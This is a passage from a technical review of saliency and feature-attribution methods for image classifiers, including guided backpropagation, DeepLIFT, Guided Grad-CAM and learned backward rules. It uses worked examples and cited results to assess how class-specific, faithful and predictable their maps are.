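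That makes sense if the user wants only the units that directly support the class. In a deeper network, however, a lower unit may support the class by suppressing the third unit, and RectGrad loses this support when it blocks the negative signal. Kim and colleagues' other reason was that the two-sided maps often highlighted the background or missed the object's distinctive features. This judges the maps by how they look, and the background may have affected the network's output. Khakzar (2023), in *Rethinking Feature Attribution for Neural Network Explanation*, points out that a method that recovers conspicuous image features regardless of the network will pass a visual evaluation.

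### DeepLIFT and the mixing of signs

DeepLIFT was the only modified backpropagation method that passed Sixt and colleagues' tests. It takes the difference between the logit for an image and the logit for a reference, such as an all-zero image or a blurred copy, and traces it back to the pixels. With (0, 0) as the reference in the two-pixel network, DeepLIFT gives (2, −1) for class A and (2, −5) for class B. The values add up to the change in each logit, and the second pixel correctly counts against both classes.

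DeepLIFT records positive and negative contributions separately but lets each affect the other. For units whose activation is above its reference value, the positive part of the signal is

r⁺ = (W⁺)ᵀ r⁺ₐ + (W⁻)ᵀ r⁻ₐ

Here W⁺ and W⁻ contain the layer's positive and negative weights, and r⁺ₐ and r⁻ₐ are the positive and negative signals from the layer above. A negative signal that passes through a negative weight becomes positive. Unlike guided backpropagation, DeepLIFT can therefore credit a unit that helps a class by suppressing evidence against it.

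To test whether this mixing explained DeepLIFT's success, Sixt and colleagues removed it. In their altered version, positive signals pass only through positive weights and negative signals only through negative weights, which gives two separate chains of matrices. In the positive chain every matrix is non-negative, and in the negative chain the product of any two matrices is non-negative, so by their theorem both chains should converge. In the experiment, the altered DeepLIFT converged as predicted and was among the fastest methods to do so, while the original did not converge.

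The earlier two-by-two matrix with rows (2, −1) and (1, 2) keeps perpendicular signals perpendicular. If we replace the −1 with 0, their cosine similarity rises from 0 to 0.45 after one layer, 0.71 after two and 0.83 after three.

Sixt and colleagues concluded that negative signals are crucial for later layers to influence the map. The ablation supports a slightly narrower conclusion. The altered DeepLIFT still had negative signals but kept them apart from the positive ones, so the two also have to mix. There also have to be enough negative signals, since a version of layer-wise relevance propagation that gives positive contributions twice the weight of negative ones still converged.

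Versions of layer-wise relevance propagation with strong enough negative contributions did not converge, but their maps were rather noisy. DeepLIFT also restores the influence of the later layers, but its maps are harder to read than guided backpropagation's. Cheng, Fang and colleagues (2021), in *TSGB*, describe DeepLIFT's maps as noisy and found that they highlight most objects in the foreground, including irrelevant ones.

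### Multiplying by a class heatmap

Guided Grad-CAM leaves the guided backpropagation map as it is and multiplies it by a heatmap that depends on the class. *Grad-CAM* builds the heatmap from the last convolutional layer, where units respond to object parts but still have a position in the image. Let Aₖ be the grid of activations for filter k. The filter's weight wₖ is the derivative of the logit with respect to these activations, averaged over all positions, and

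heatmap = ReLU( Σₖ wₖ Aₖ )

In VGG-16 this grid has 14 by 14 cells, so each cell corresponds to a square 16 pixels wide in an image of 224 by 224 pixels. The method smoothly enlarges the heatmap to the size of the image and multiplies it by the guided map, pixel by pixel.

The heatmap is computed with a ReLU but is still sensitive to the class, because the ReLU is applied after the sum. Suppose one filter responds to a cat's head on the left of a photograph and another to a dog's head on the right. For "tiger cat" their weights might be 1 and −1. The sum is positive on the left and negative on the right, so the ReLU removes only the dog. If we made both weights positive before adding, the heatmap would show both animals. When Khakzar and colleagues took absolute values before the sum, the correlation between heatmaps for the highest- and lowest-scoring classes rose from 0.03 to 0.69.

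Guided Grad-CAM multiplies the guided backpropagation map by the Grad-CAM heatmap, which corrects much of guided backpropagation's poor localization. If the heatmap covers the cat and not the dog, the product shows only the cat. Guided Grad-CAM also agreed better with occlusion than guided backpropagation did, and people could more often tell which class a Guided Grad-CAM map explained.

Multiplying by the heatmap can't repair the fine detail. Suppose two neighbouring pixels have guided values of 3 and −1 for both "tiger cat" and "boxer". If the heatmap is 0.8 at both pixels for "tiger cat" and 0.1 for "boxer", the products are 2.4 and −0.8 for "tiger cat", and 0.3 and −0.1 for "boxer". The "tiger cat" values are eight times as large, but the pattern is the same. A smooth heatmap has nearly equal values at neighbouring pixels, and since it is never negative, it can't turn evidence for a class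 into evidence against it.

*Grad-CAM* shows a combined map for "tiger cat" that includes the animal's stripes, ears and eyes, and describes these as important for recognizing that kind of cat. They may well be, but the guided map for "boxer" shows the same stripes. The stripes appear in the combined map because they are in the guided map and the heatmap covers them, so the details would look much the same for any other class whose heatmap covered the cat. *Grad-CAM* also reports that replacing guided backpropagation with DeconvNet gives similar results, though with more artefacts.

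*Grad-CAM* reports that heatmaps computed from earlier layers, which have a finer grid, get progressively worse towards the input. According to Rebuffi and colleagues, this is because averaging the derivative over all positions removes the class information in those layers. Taking absolute values before the sum makes the early heatmaps look clean. However, in the four earlier blocks of VGG-16, Khakzar and colleagues found correlations of 0.94 to 0.99 between the heatmaps for different classes, so these sharper heatmaps barely change with the class, as with guided backpropagation.

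### Strengthening the evidence against a class

Target-selective gradient backpropagation, which Cheng and colleagues proposed in 2021, aims to produce a detailed, class-specific map in a single backward pass. They first examined units just below the logits of a VGG-16. One unit that raised the "tiger cat" logit responded to dogs' heads as well as cats' heads. Another, which lowered that logit, responded to dogs and background but not to cats. A backward pass through only the units that lowered the logit gave a map that concentrated on the cat. This fits the results on DeepLIFT, since a cat's head suppresses these "non-cat" units and so raises the logit.

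Their rule therefore multiplies the negative weights of the final layer by a factor E:

E = α · (sum of positive contributions) / (sum of negative contributions, without their sign)

The constant α is close to 1. In the two-pixel network, the positive contributions to class A add up to 2 and the negative ones to 1. With α = 1, E is 2, so the second unit's weight of −1 becomes −2, and the evidence against the class then equals the evidence for it. Any fully connected layers below the final one keep their original weights, both positive and negative.

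The same formula weakens the evidence against a class with a negative logit. Class B has positive contributions of 2 and negative contributions of 5, so E is 0.4 and its weight of −5 becomes −2. The two active units then send down the same signals for B as for A, although B's logit is much lower. The example has too few units to represent a real network, but it shows that the rule can remove a real difference between classes.

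In the convolutional layers, the rule replaces the weights with activations. At each position in the upper layer, it multiplies the activations by their signals, adds up the results over all filters, and divides the total by the sum of the activations in the window below. Every active unit in that window receives the same share, whichever filter it belongs to. Cheng and colleagues chose activations because, unlike weights, they depend on the image.

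The rule therefore has much the same limitation as Guided Grad-CAM. In a plain network such as VGG-16, adding up the filters reduces the class information to one number per position of the last convolutional layer. Activations and pooling positions, which are the same for every class, then determine how this number spreads to the pixels. Changing the class can make a region brighter or darker but can't highlight one feature over another at the same position.

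Cheng and colleagues tested the method by drawing boxes around objects in ImageNet photographs. Its error on VGG-16 was 43.46%, compared with 46.41% for Grad-CAM, 51.46% for the gradient map and 55.32% for DeepLIFT. On ResNet-50, the method beat Grad-CAM by only 0.24 percentage points. It also had the best deletion score (lower is better), at 0.1564, just ahead of DeepLIFT's 0.1621.

Both parts of the rule lowered the error on VGG-16. The error was 52.99% with ordinary gradients throughout. Changing only the final layer lowered it to 48.60%, and changing only the convolutional layers lowered it to 51.70%. Replacing the convolutional rule with an edge detector made the deletion score 11.06% worse, so the detail that the convolutional rule adds is more than outlines.

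The method is clearly better than guided backpropagation at locating the chosen class, and its maps changed when Cheng and colleagues randomized the weights. The box and deletion scores don't test whether the fine detail is specific to that class, and the rule itself suggests that most of the detail isn't.

### Learning the way back

*Mutual Information Preserving Back-propagation* (2021) criticizes earlier backward rules for having no clear connection to the decision. Its method learns a rule from data. Starting from the logit of one class, it trains a function to reconstruct the activations of the layer below, then trains another to reconstruct the next layer from that result, and continues downwards. For a fully connected layer the function is linear:

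X ≈ W S + b

where S is the reconstructed signal from above, X contains the true activations, and W and b make the average squared error small. The goal is to preserve the information that the input and the output share. Multiplying the learned weights of successive layers gives the attribution map.

The learned rule can solve Kindermans and colleagues' two-pixel problem, where the input is (s + d, d) and the model outputs s. If s and d are independent, the best linear reconstruction of the pixels from the output has weights (1, 0). The rule therefore marks the first pixel, which contains the signal, and ignores the second, which contains only the distractor. As with RectGrad and the noise patch, this shows where the information is in the data, but not everything the model uses.

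These learned functions describe a whole class, not a particular image. The method adapts them to an image by setting the signal to zero at every unit that was inactive on the forward pass. Without this step, different images of the same class had almost identical maps. Much of the difference between images' maps therefore comes from which units were active on the forward pass, information that guided backpropagation also uses. Unlike guided backpropagation, the learned method has no backward ReLU, so negative signals can pass.

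The paper measured how much information the reconstructions preserved by feeding them back into the network and comparing the logits. On average, the logits differed from the originals by 10.1% for a fully connected network on MNIST, 16.5% for a convolutional network on MNIST and 21.1% for one on CIFAR-10. The reconstructions therefore kept much, but not all, of the information the networks used.

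On ImageNet, the method distinguished classes well. Its map for "bull mastiff" showed only the dog and its map for "tiger cat" only the cat, while guided backpropagation gave nearly the same map for both. The paper also reports the share of top-ranked pixels that fell inside the box around an object, using as many top-ranked pixels as the box contains. On VGG-19, the share was 64.8% for the learned method, 51.8% for SmoothGrad, 48.6% for Grad-CAM and 39.8% for guided backpropagation.

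However, for these large networks the paper trained the backward functions mainly for the layers between the logits and the last convolutional features. This produced a 7 by 7 map, which it enlarged to image size as in Grad-CAM. This approach avoided the layers where other backward rules lose class information, but its maps lack the fine detail that made guided backpropagation attractive. The ImageNet results show that the method can locate a class, but they do not show that a learned rule can explain individual pixels in a deep network.

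### Changing the network instead

Kim and colleagues suspected that gradient maps are noisy because networks let irrelevant features through. If so, a better backward rule reduces the noise without removing its cause. They also noted that networks trained to resist adversarial attacks have much cleaner gradient maps. *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps*, from March 2026, uses this kind of training and keeps the true gradient.

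Like Dombrowski and colleagues, the paper links unstable maps to curvature. For a model with one layer, f(x) = H(w · x), where H is a smooth activation function, it shows that

‖map(x′) − map(x)‖ ≤ max|H″| · ‖w‖² · ‖x′ − x‖

Here H″, the second derivative of H, measures how sharply the slope of H changes. With less curvature and smaller weights, a small change in the image therefore changes the gradient map less. The proof doesn't extend to deep networks, where the paper relies on experiments.

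Adversarial training searches for the small change to each training image that most increases the network's error, then trains the network on the altered image. The paper adds a smoothing block after the first convolutional layer or group of layers. The block blurs each grid of activations, recombines the blurred grids with learned weights, and adds the result to the original activations.

The experiments compared three versions of each network on Fashion MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNette, a set of ten easy ImageNet classes. The table gives the results for gradient maps. The instability score measures how much a map changes relative to the change in the logits. The removal score measures how quickly the network fails as the pixels the map ranks highest are removed.

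| Measure | Dataset | Ordinary training | Adversarial training | Adversarial training with smoothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy (higher is better) | Fashion MNIST | 89.9% | 79.9% | 80.3% |
| | CIFAR-10 | 90.9% | 80.5% | 80.8% |
| | ImageNette | 96.3% | 70.8% | 66.6% |
| Instability (lower is better) | Fashion MNIST | 11.03 | 13.12 | 11.77 |
| | CIFAR-10 | 2.33 | 2.55 | 2.54 |
| | ImageNette | 2.74 | 2.88 | 2.77 |
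| Removal score (higher is better) | Fashion MNIST | 0.22 | 0.21 | 0.23 |
| | CIFAR-10 | 0.20 | 0.23 | 0.24 |
| | ImageNette | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.19 |

Adversarial training concentrated the maps on fewer pixels, especially on the two datasets of small images. It also made the maps more stable when random noise was added to the input, but less stable relative to the logits. Smoothing restored some of that stability, though ordinary training still had the best instability score on every dataset. The removal scores improved slightly, with the largest gain on ImageNette.

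People also preferred the new maps. In the survey, 65 graduate students rated whether the maps gave enough information, and the average score out of 5 was 2.08 for ordinary training, 2.99 for adversarial training and 3.33 with smoothing. These ratings measure readability rather than faithfulness.

The clearer maps come with a large loss of accuracy. On ImageNette, the network with the clearest maps misclassified about a third of the images, compared with fewer than 4% for the ordinary network. It also gained little resistance to attack, classifying 13.5% of attacked images correctly.

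Retraining also changes what the map explains. A clear gradient map of the new network shows how that network responds to small changes in the image, but it doesn't explain why the network a hospital already uses made a particular diagnosis. Retraining may suit someone who hasn't yet chosen a network and can accept lower accuracy. The paper tested the gradient map and Integrated Gradients but not guided backpropagation, and retraining wouldn't stop the backward ReLU from discarding negative signals.

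## Forecasting how the method will behave

Kim and colleagues expected RectGrad's maps to change with the class, but in later tests they hardly did. If a method's inventors can misjudge it, its users probably will too. In *Towards Predictable Feature Attribution* (2021), Zheng, Sang, Wang and Xu proposed predictability as a standard for attribution methods, alongside lucidity and faithfulness. They also introduced TR-GBP, a revision of guided backpropagation intended to be easier to predict. In March 2025, three of them published a theory of why guided backpropagation and its relatives behave as they do, and tested it by forecasting the results of new experiments.

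### The case for predictability

The 2021 paper argues that unexpected behaviour leads people to trust a method too much. Suppose a network labels a photograph of a dog as "cat", and the guided map outlines the dog. The map would have outlined the dog for almost any class, so it gives no information about the cause of the mistake. A user who knew this beforehand would look for the cause elsewhere, but one who assumes that maps depend on the class will conclude that the network mistook the dog's shape for a cat's.

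The paper also claims that intuitive improvements in lucidity or faithfulness tend to reduce predictability. Guided Grad-CAM is an example. Ordinary guided backpropagation outlines the objects whichever class the user chooses, a fault that is easy to remember. In Guided Grad-CAM, the chosen class changes which region is highlighted but mostly doesn't change the details inside it. The method is more faithful, but users need to know how it combines two maps to predict which parts will change.

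Some improvements don't have this drawback, though. Computing a map with softplus limits how sharply the map can change between similar images, which makes it both more predictable and harder to manipulate.

TR-GBP is based on a theoretical analysis of guided backpropagation, not just on a search for better lucidity and faithfulness scores. The 2021 paper claims that TR-GBP gives sharper maps, removes guided backpropagation's problems with faithfulness, and lets users distinguish a network's errors from errors in the explanation. The last claim matters most for predictability. Establishing it would take an experiment in which people judged whether the network or the attribution method was at fault for strange maps, since neither sharper maps nor better faithfulness scores would show that people can tell the difference.

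A theoretical basis doesn't guarantee predictability either. Deep Taylor Decomposition approximates each unit by a linear function around a root point, a reference point that the user chooses. People had cited its theory as a reason to trust its maps. Sixt and Landgraf (2022), in *A Rigorous Study of the Deep Taylor Decomposition*, showed that the method reduces to gradient × input if the root points stay constant near the image. If they may vary with the image, some choice of root points can justify any map, so no one can use the theory to forecast which map the method will produce.

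Predictability is also ambiguous, because users might predict the map from the photograph alone or from what the network relied on. If they can predict it from the photograph alone, they learn nothing about the network from it. The second kind is more useful. If users know that the map will mark the snow when the network relied on the snow, and the dog when it relied on the dog, they can work backwards from the map to what the network used. This requires the map to be at least somewhat faithful.

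### How active units add up to the image

Zheng, Sang and Xu (2025) explain guided backpropagation, RectGrad, layer-wise relevance propagation and Deep Taylor Decomposition by a step that these methods share, which they call the negative filtering rule. The rule discards negative signals on the way down and combines the weights of active units. In guided backpropagation it takes its simplest form:

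signal passed down = Σ max(Rᵢ, 0) · wᵢ, summed over the active units i

Here Rᵢ is the signal that reaches unit i from above and wᵢ is the unit's list of weights. The first theorem covers one hidden layer with many units, whose random weights favour no direction and are unrelated to the signals from above. The argument is nearly the same as for the image-recovery theorem, although the weights don't have to be Gaussian. Active units' weights lean towards the input, so their sum does too.

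The second theorem concerns the cascade through several layers, where the signals from above are no longer unrelated to the weights. In the theory this helps, because a signal that already resembles a layer's activations produces an even better copy of the layer below. Suppose the signal at each unit equals the unit's activation, and write h for the input to that layer. With Gaussian weights of standard deviation c, the average contribution of a unit is then

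average of ReLU(w · h) · w = (c²/2) · h

This average is proportional to h itself, so the contrast between bright and dim patches survives, whereas the one-layer theorem evens it out.

Fewer filters are also enough to roughly reconstruct the patch. With 256 random filters of 27 weights each, the formula for one layer gives a cosine similarity between the reconstructed and true patches of about 0.7 if the signals are unrelated to the activations, and about 0.9 if they match.

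The resemblance begins when the rule removes the negative signals and those at inactive units. The output weights do not depend on the image, but in a wide random layer the remaining signals have a cosine similarity of about 0.45 to the layer's activations. The signals and activations are both zero at every inactive unit and never negative elsewhere, which is enough to make them partly alike.

Random weights are a strong assumption, but part of the tendency doesn't depend on them. Take any ReLU network without biases, the constants that most networks add to each unit's weighted sum. At each layer, multiply every unit's signal by its activation and add up the products. Passing the signals down through the weights leaves this total unchanged. Setting negative signals to zero can only raise it, because activations are never negative. At the bottom, therefore,

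Σ mapᵢ · xᵢ ≥ the sum of the positive contributions to the logit

For the gradient map, the same total equals the logit, which can be negative. In the two-pixel network with input (2, 1), the guided map (1, 0) gives a total of 2 for both classes, while the gradient maps give 1 for class A and −3 for class B.

The guided map of a network without biases can therefore never point away from the image, even after training. It may still align only weakly with the image, because most of the map's length could lie in other directions. VGG-16 also has biases, which can keep a unit active even though its weights point away from the input. So the exact result explains why the map tends to point towards the image, but not how closely it does. The theory still predicts strong alignment only if the weights are spread over many directions, and training makes them less evenly spread.

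### Three forecasts about VGG-16

It is fairly easy to fit a theory to behaviour that is already known. By 2025, researchers had attributed the survival of some maps under randomization of the top layers to image recovery, convergence to a rank-1 matrix and the persistence of large activations. *Value bounds and Convergence Analysis for Averages of LRP attributions* (2025) added another explanation for layer-wise relevance propagation. It derives upper and lower bounds on the method's values and studies the average of its maps over m randomly altered inputs. The error of that average shrinks as 1/√m, the same rate as for gradients but with different constants. The paper attributes the method's low sensitivity to random top layers to this finding.

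Zheng and colleagues tried to distinguish their theory from rival theories by predicting new results on VGG-16. All three predictions were correct, but they are weaker evidence against the other theories than they first appear.

One forecast concerned the distribution of random weights. If alignment needs only weights that favour no direction, then drawing them from a ring around zero should work as well as drawing them from a Gaussian distribution, and both should do better than a uniform distribution. In a plane, for example, filters of length r that point in random directions make an average contribution of

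(r/π) · y/‖y‖

for a patch y, which again points exactly at the patch. The experiment agreed with the forecast.

This counts against the view that the weights have to be Gaussian. However, the proof by Nie and colleagues uses the Gaussian distribution mainly because it is the same in every direction, and a ring is too. Gaussian filters with many weights also lie close to a ring, or more exactly a thin shell, because their lengths vary little. The length varies by only about 14% around its average for a filter with 27 weights, and by about 3% for one with 576 weights, as in VGG-16's second layer.

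The poorer result for uniform weights is more surprising. Suppose each filter has two weights, drawn independently and uniformly between −1 and 1, and the patch is (2, 1). The average contribution is about (0.23, 0.08), which points at 20 degrees, compared with 27 for the patch. The corners of the square of possible weights pull the average away from the patch's direction, but the cosine similarity is still 0.993. The effect usually shrinks with more weights per filter, because a sum of many independent terms is nearly Gaussian whatever each term's distribution. Lack of symmetry should therefore cause only a small loss under this kind of sampling, and a large gap would need another explanation.

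Another forecast was that setting most of the weights in the top layers to zero would disrupt the maps much more than randomizing those weights, because it leaves far fewer active units to add together. In the earlier example with 256 filters and signals unrelated to the activations, setting nine tenths of the output weights to zero lowers the cosine similarity from about 0.7 to about 0.3.

The image-recovery theorem supports the same forecast, because it requires many filters. The rank-1 theorem of Sixt and colleagues doesn't contradict the forecast. It doesn't cover guided backpropagation, and it excludes cases in which the limiting matrix has a column of zeros or two columns at right angles. Deleting most weights pushes a matrix towards such cases. For example, each multiplication by the matrix with rows (2, 1) and (1, 2) makes different signals more alike. If we set the two 1s to zero,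 the signals keep their original directions however many times we multiply.

The forecast is somewhat at odds with the account based on large activations. If a random selection of weights survives, large activations should still contribute more than small ones on average, so one might expect the maps to survive too. But Binder and colleagues proved their result for a single unit with normally distributed weights, not for layers made mostly of zeros, so the experiment limits how far their argument applies without refuting it.

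The third forecast tested that account more directly. If large activations produce the stable pattern, a map that starts from units with small activations should look different, whereas if alignment produces it, the size of the activations shouldn't matter as long as the signal starts high enough in the network to pass through many layers. Zheng and colleagues found that small activations in high layers gave the same maps as large ones.

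That is a good reason not to explain guided backpropagation's stability by large activations alone. But Binder and colleagues' argument applies to guided backpropagation only loosely. They link activations to maps by assuming that an input which contributes more to a unit also receives a larger value in the map. They prove this for gradient × input, Shapley values (which average a feature's effect over all combinations of the other features) and one version of layer-wise relevance propagation. Guided backpropagation can easily violate this assumption. For example, two inputs with activations of 10 and 1 and weights of 0.1 and 0.5 contribute 1 and 0.5, but guided backpropagation sends them signals proportional to their weights, so the smaller contributor gets five times as much.

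The result was also less novel than the other two. In 2020, Sixt and colleagues had already sent random signals down from late layers, and with guided backpropagation the signals' cosine similarity reached at least 0.99. If random signals end up almost identical, signals from weakly and strongly active units should too. Mahendran and Vedaldi had found much the same in 2016 when they started from different units deep in the network.

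The forecasts support the idea that adding up many active units makes the maps stable, but they don't show that only the 2025 theory could have predicted the results. The theory's main advantage is that it uses one mechanism to account for all three results and the familiar insensitivity to random weights, across methods that earlier theorems treated separately.

### Using alignment to study errors

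Zheng and colleagues also propose two ways to use the maps. One is to compare maps from different layers when the network misclassifies an image, to see how the information changes through the network. For instance, a map that starts from an early layer might show a whole bird on a branch, while one from a later layer shows only the branch. That would suggest that the filters between those layers had stopped responding to the bird.

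This is plausible because trained convolutional layers removed background from the guided map in the partly trained networks that Nie and colleagues studied. But trained fully connected layers hardly changed the map. Comparing layers could therefore find an error caused by a filter missing the bird, but not one caused by the last layers giving the bird's features the wrong weights. If the bird is still visible in the highest map, the error could lie above that layer, or the map could be copying edges that the network gave little weight.

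The second use is to feed the map back into the network as if it were an image and score the network's response. If the map contains the information behind the decision, the network should be able to use it. The scores have two peaks, which suggests that the network responds to some maps very differently from others. Zheng and colleagues also apply the score to four backdoor attacks, in which someone tampers with the network's training so that a trigger, such as a small pattern in the corner of an image, makes it give the attacker's chosen answer. The text names CIFAR-10 as the dataset but a figure caption names ImageNet, so it is unclear which images the results describe.

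Feeding the map back into the network tests whether the network itself can use the pattern, which a person's opinion of the map can't show. A map that looks clear to a person might fail. But a high score is weak evidence that the map explains a decision, because the original photograph would pass perfectly, and the output of an edge detector might too.

The two-pixel network shows how the score can mislead. Its guided map for the input (2, 1) is (1, 0), whichever class we explain. If we feed (1, 0) back in, the logits are 2 for class A and −1 for class B, so the network predicts A even when we computed the map to explain B. The map preserves what the network needs to repeat its prediction, but not the evidence for B that the user asked about.

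A useful control would feed the trained network maps from a network with random weights, which copy the photograph more completely. If the trained network recognized these as well as its own maps, the score would be measuring how complete the copy is. For backdoors, a similar control would feed the attacked network a map from a clean network, which never learned the trigger. A trigger with strong edges might survive in both networks' maps, and the attacked network would then respond to it even in the clean network's map.

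### What resemblance to the input means

Both theories say that guided backpropagation partly copies the image, but they disagree mainly about how to interpret the copy. Nie and colleagues conclude that it is unrelated to the network's decision, while Zheng and colleagues interpret it as showing the information that the decision used. Neither interpretation fits all the evidence, but the second is defensible if we say that the information was available for the decision rather than used in it.

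The two readings differ most over a network with random weights, whose guided map shows nearly the whole photograph. Someone who follows Zheng and colleagues could argue that this map is correct, because a random network filters out little of the image and its logits depend on almost every pixel. The measurements by Spiridonov and colleagues support part of this argument, since random convolutional layers kept about as much of their input as trained ones. But the guided map shows only that a pixel's information got through the network, not whether the pixel raised or lowered the logit.

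The maps' insensitivity to class also suggests that they show the information available to the last layer rather than the information that supported a particular class. The available information is the same for every class, so a map of it should hardly change with the class, and guided maps for the highest- and lowest-scoring classes have a correlation of 0.99. That correlation is very hard to reconcile with maps of supporting information, which should differ between "tiger cat" and "boxer".

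Guided backpropagation also leaves out information that the network used. In the two-pixel network with input (2, 1), class A leads class B by 4 points. Both classes gain equally from the first pixel, so for small changes to the image the lead is exactly four times the value of the second pixel. The guided map assigns that pixel zero for both classes, even though the choice between A and B depends on it.

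Sixt and colleagues cite research which found that convolutional networks rely more on texture than on shape. For example, they misclassify a cat-shaped figure filled with elephant skin as an elephant. Modified backpropagation methods, however, tend to highlight contours. If their maps showed what the network used to decide, we would expect texture to stand out more. The comparison is rough, because texture also contains edges and some of it does appear in guided maps, but it is a reason to distrust interpretations based on the most visible lines.

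Training changes what the filters respond to, and the maps reflect that change, as Yona and Greenfeld showed with pairs of photographs. So Nie and colleagues go too far in saying that the maps have nothing to do with the decision.

As Binder and colleagues argued, the upper layers can't respond to a pixel if the lower layers don't. The parts of a photograph that disappear from a guided map may therefore be parts the network can't respond to. A blank area suggests this but doesn't prove it, because the second pixel above has a value of zero even though the network responds to it. A user could check by altering the area and seeing whether the logits change.

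Recent work still tends to treat it as a fault when maps survive randomization. Sarpong and Commey hold that a method must pass the randomization tests to be called an explanation, though passing them is not sufficient. *Playing the network backward* (2026), which develops an attribution method from game theory, interprets high similarity between maps before and after full randomization as a response to low-level structure in the input. It avoids measuring that similarity with SSIM because Binder and colleagues found the metric biased. Both positions are compatible with treating guided maps as pictures of available information, since low-level structure is much of what a random network passes on.

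### From a theorist's forecast to a user's

The 2025 forecasts show that researchers who understand the mathematics can predict some behaviour of guided backpropagation, but the 2021 paper called for a stronger kind of predictability. Users want to know what will happen if they choose another class, retrain the network or submit a slightly different photograph. They don't usually draw weights from a ring or delete most of a layer.

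The theory suggests that users can expect a map to show the stronger edges of the photograph, with some of the background missing, whatever the class. This simple rule correctly predicts several results that once surprised researchers, including that the map for "busby" still shows a panda and that randomizing the last layer changes little. A user could learn the rule in a minute without any mathematics, and it would prevent the mistake about the dog that the network labelled "cat".

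However, the rule fails in the cases where a map would be most informative. It doesn't predict which parts of the background will disappear, because that depends on the trained filters. It wrongly predicts edges from both photographs in Yona and Greenfeld's pairs. It also fails on the images that Dombrowski and colleagues manipulated.

Even if users could predict the map perfectly, they could not use it to predict how the network will behave. For example, the values of Integrated Gradients reliably add up to the change in the logit. Its map for class A in the two-pixel network is (2, −1), but setting the second pixel to zero raises the logit from 1 to 4, not to 2 as a user might infer from the map.

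*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022) generalizes this problem by proving that, for moderately rich classes of models, Integrated Gradients and SHAP can't reliably show how a model would behave if its input changed. The paper also tested attribution methods on practical tasks, such as detecting whether a model relies on a spurious feature. On images, Integrated Gradients, SHAP, the gradient map, SmoothGrad and LIME (which fits a simple model to the network's behaviour around one input) all did about as well as random guessing. On simple tables of data, the last three could do better than the first two. The tests didn't include guided backpropagation, but its maps depend only weakly on the class, so there is little reason to expect it to be an exception.

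Testing whether people can predict guided backpropagation itself would be fairly easy. Researchers could show participants a photograph with two objects and the guided map for one of them, then ask them to pick the map for the other object from several candidates, some almost identical to the first map and others showing only the second object. Another task could ask which map came from a retrained network. Half of the participants could learn the simple rule first, and comparing the two groups would show how much of the theorist's knowledge a user can apply. To test the more useful, conditional kind of predictability, researchers could tell participants what a specially trained network relies on, such as snow, and ask them to choose its map.
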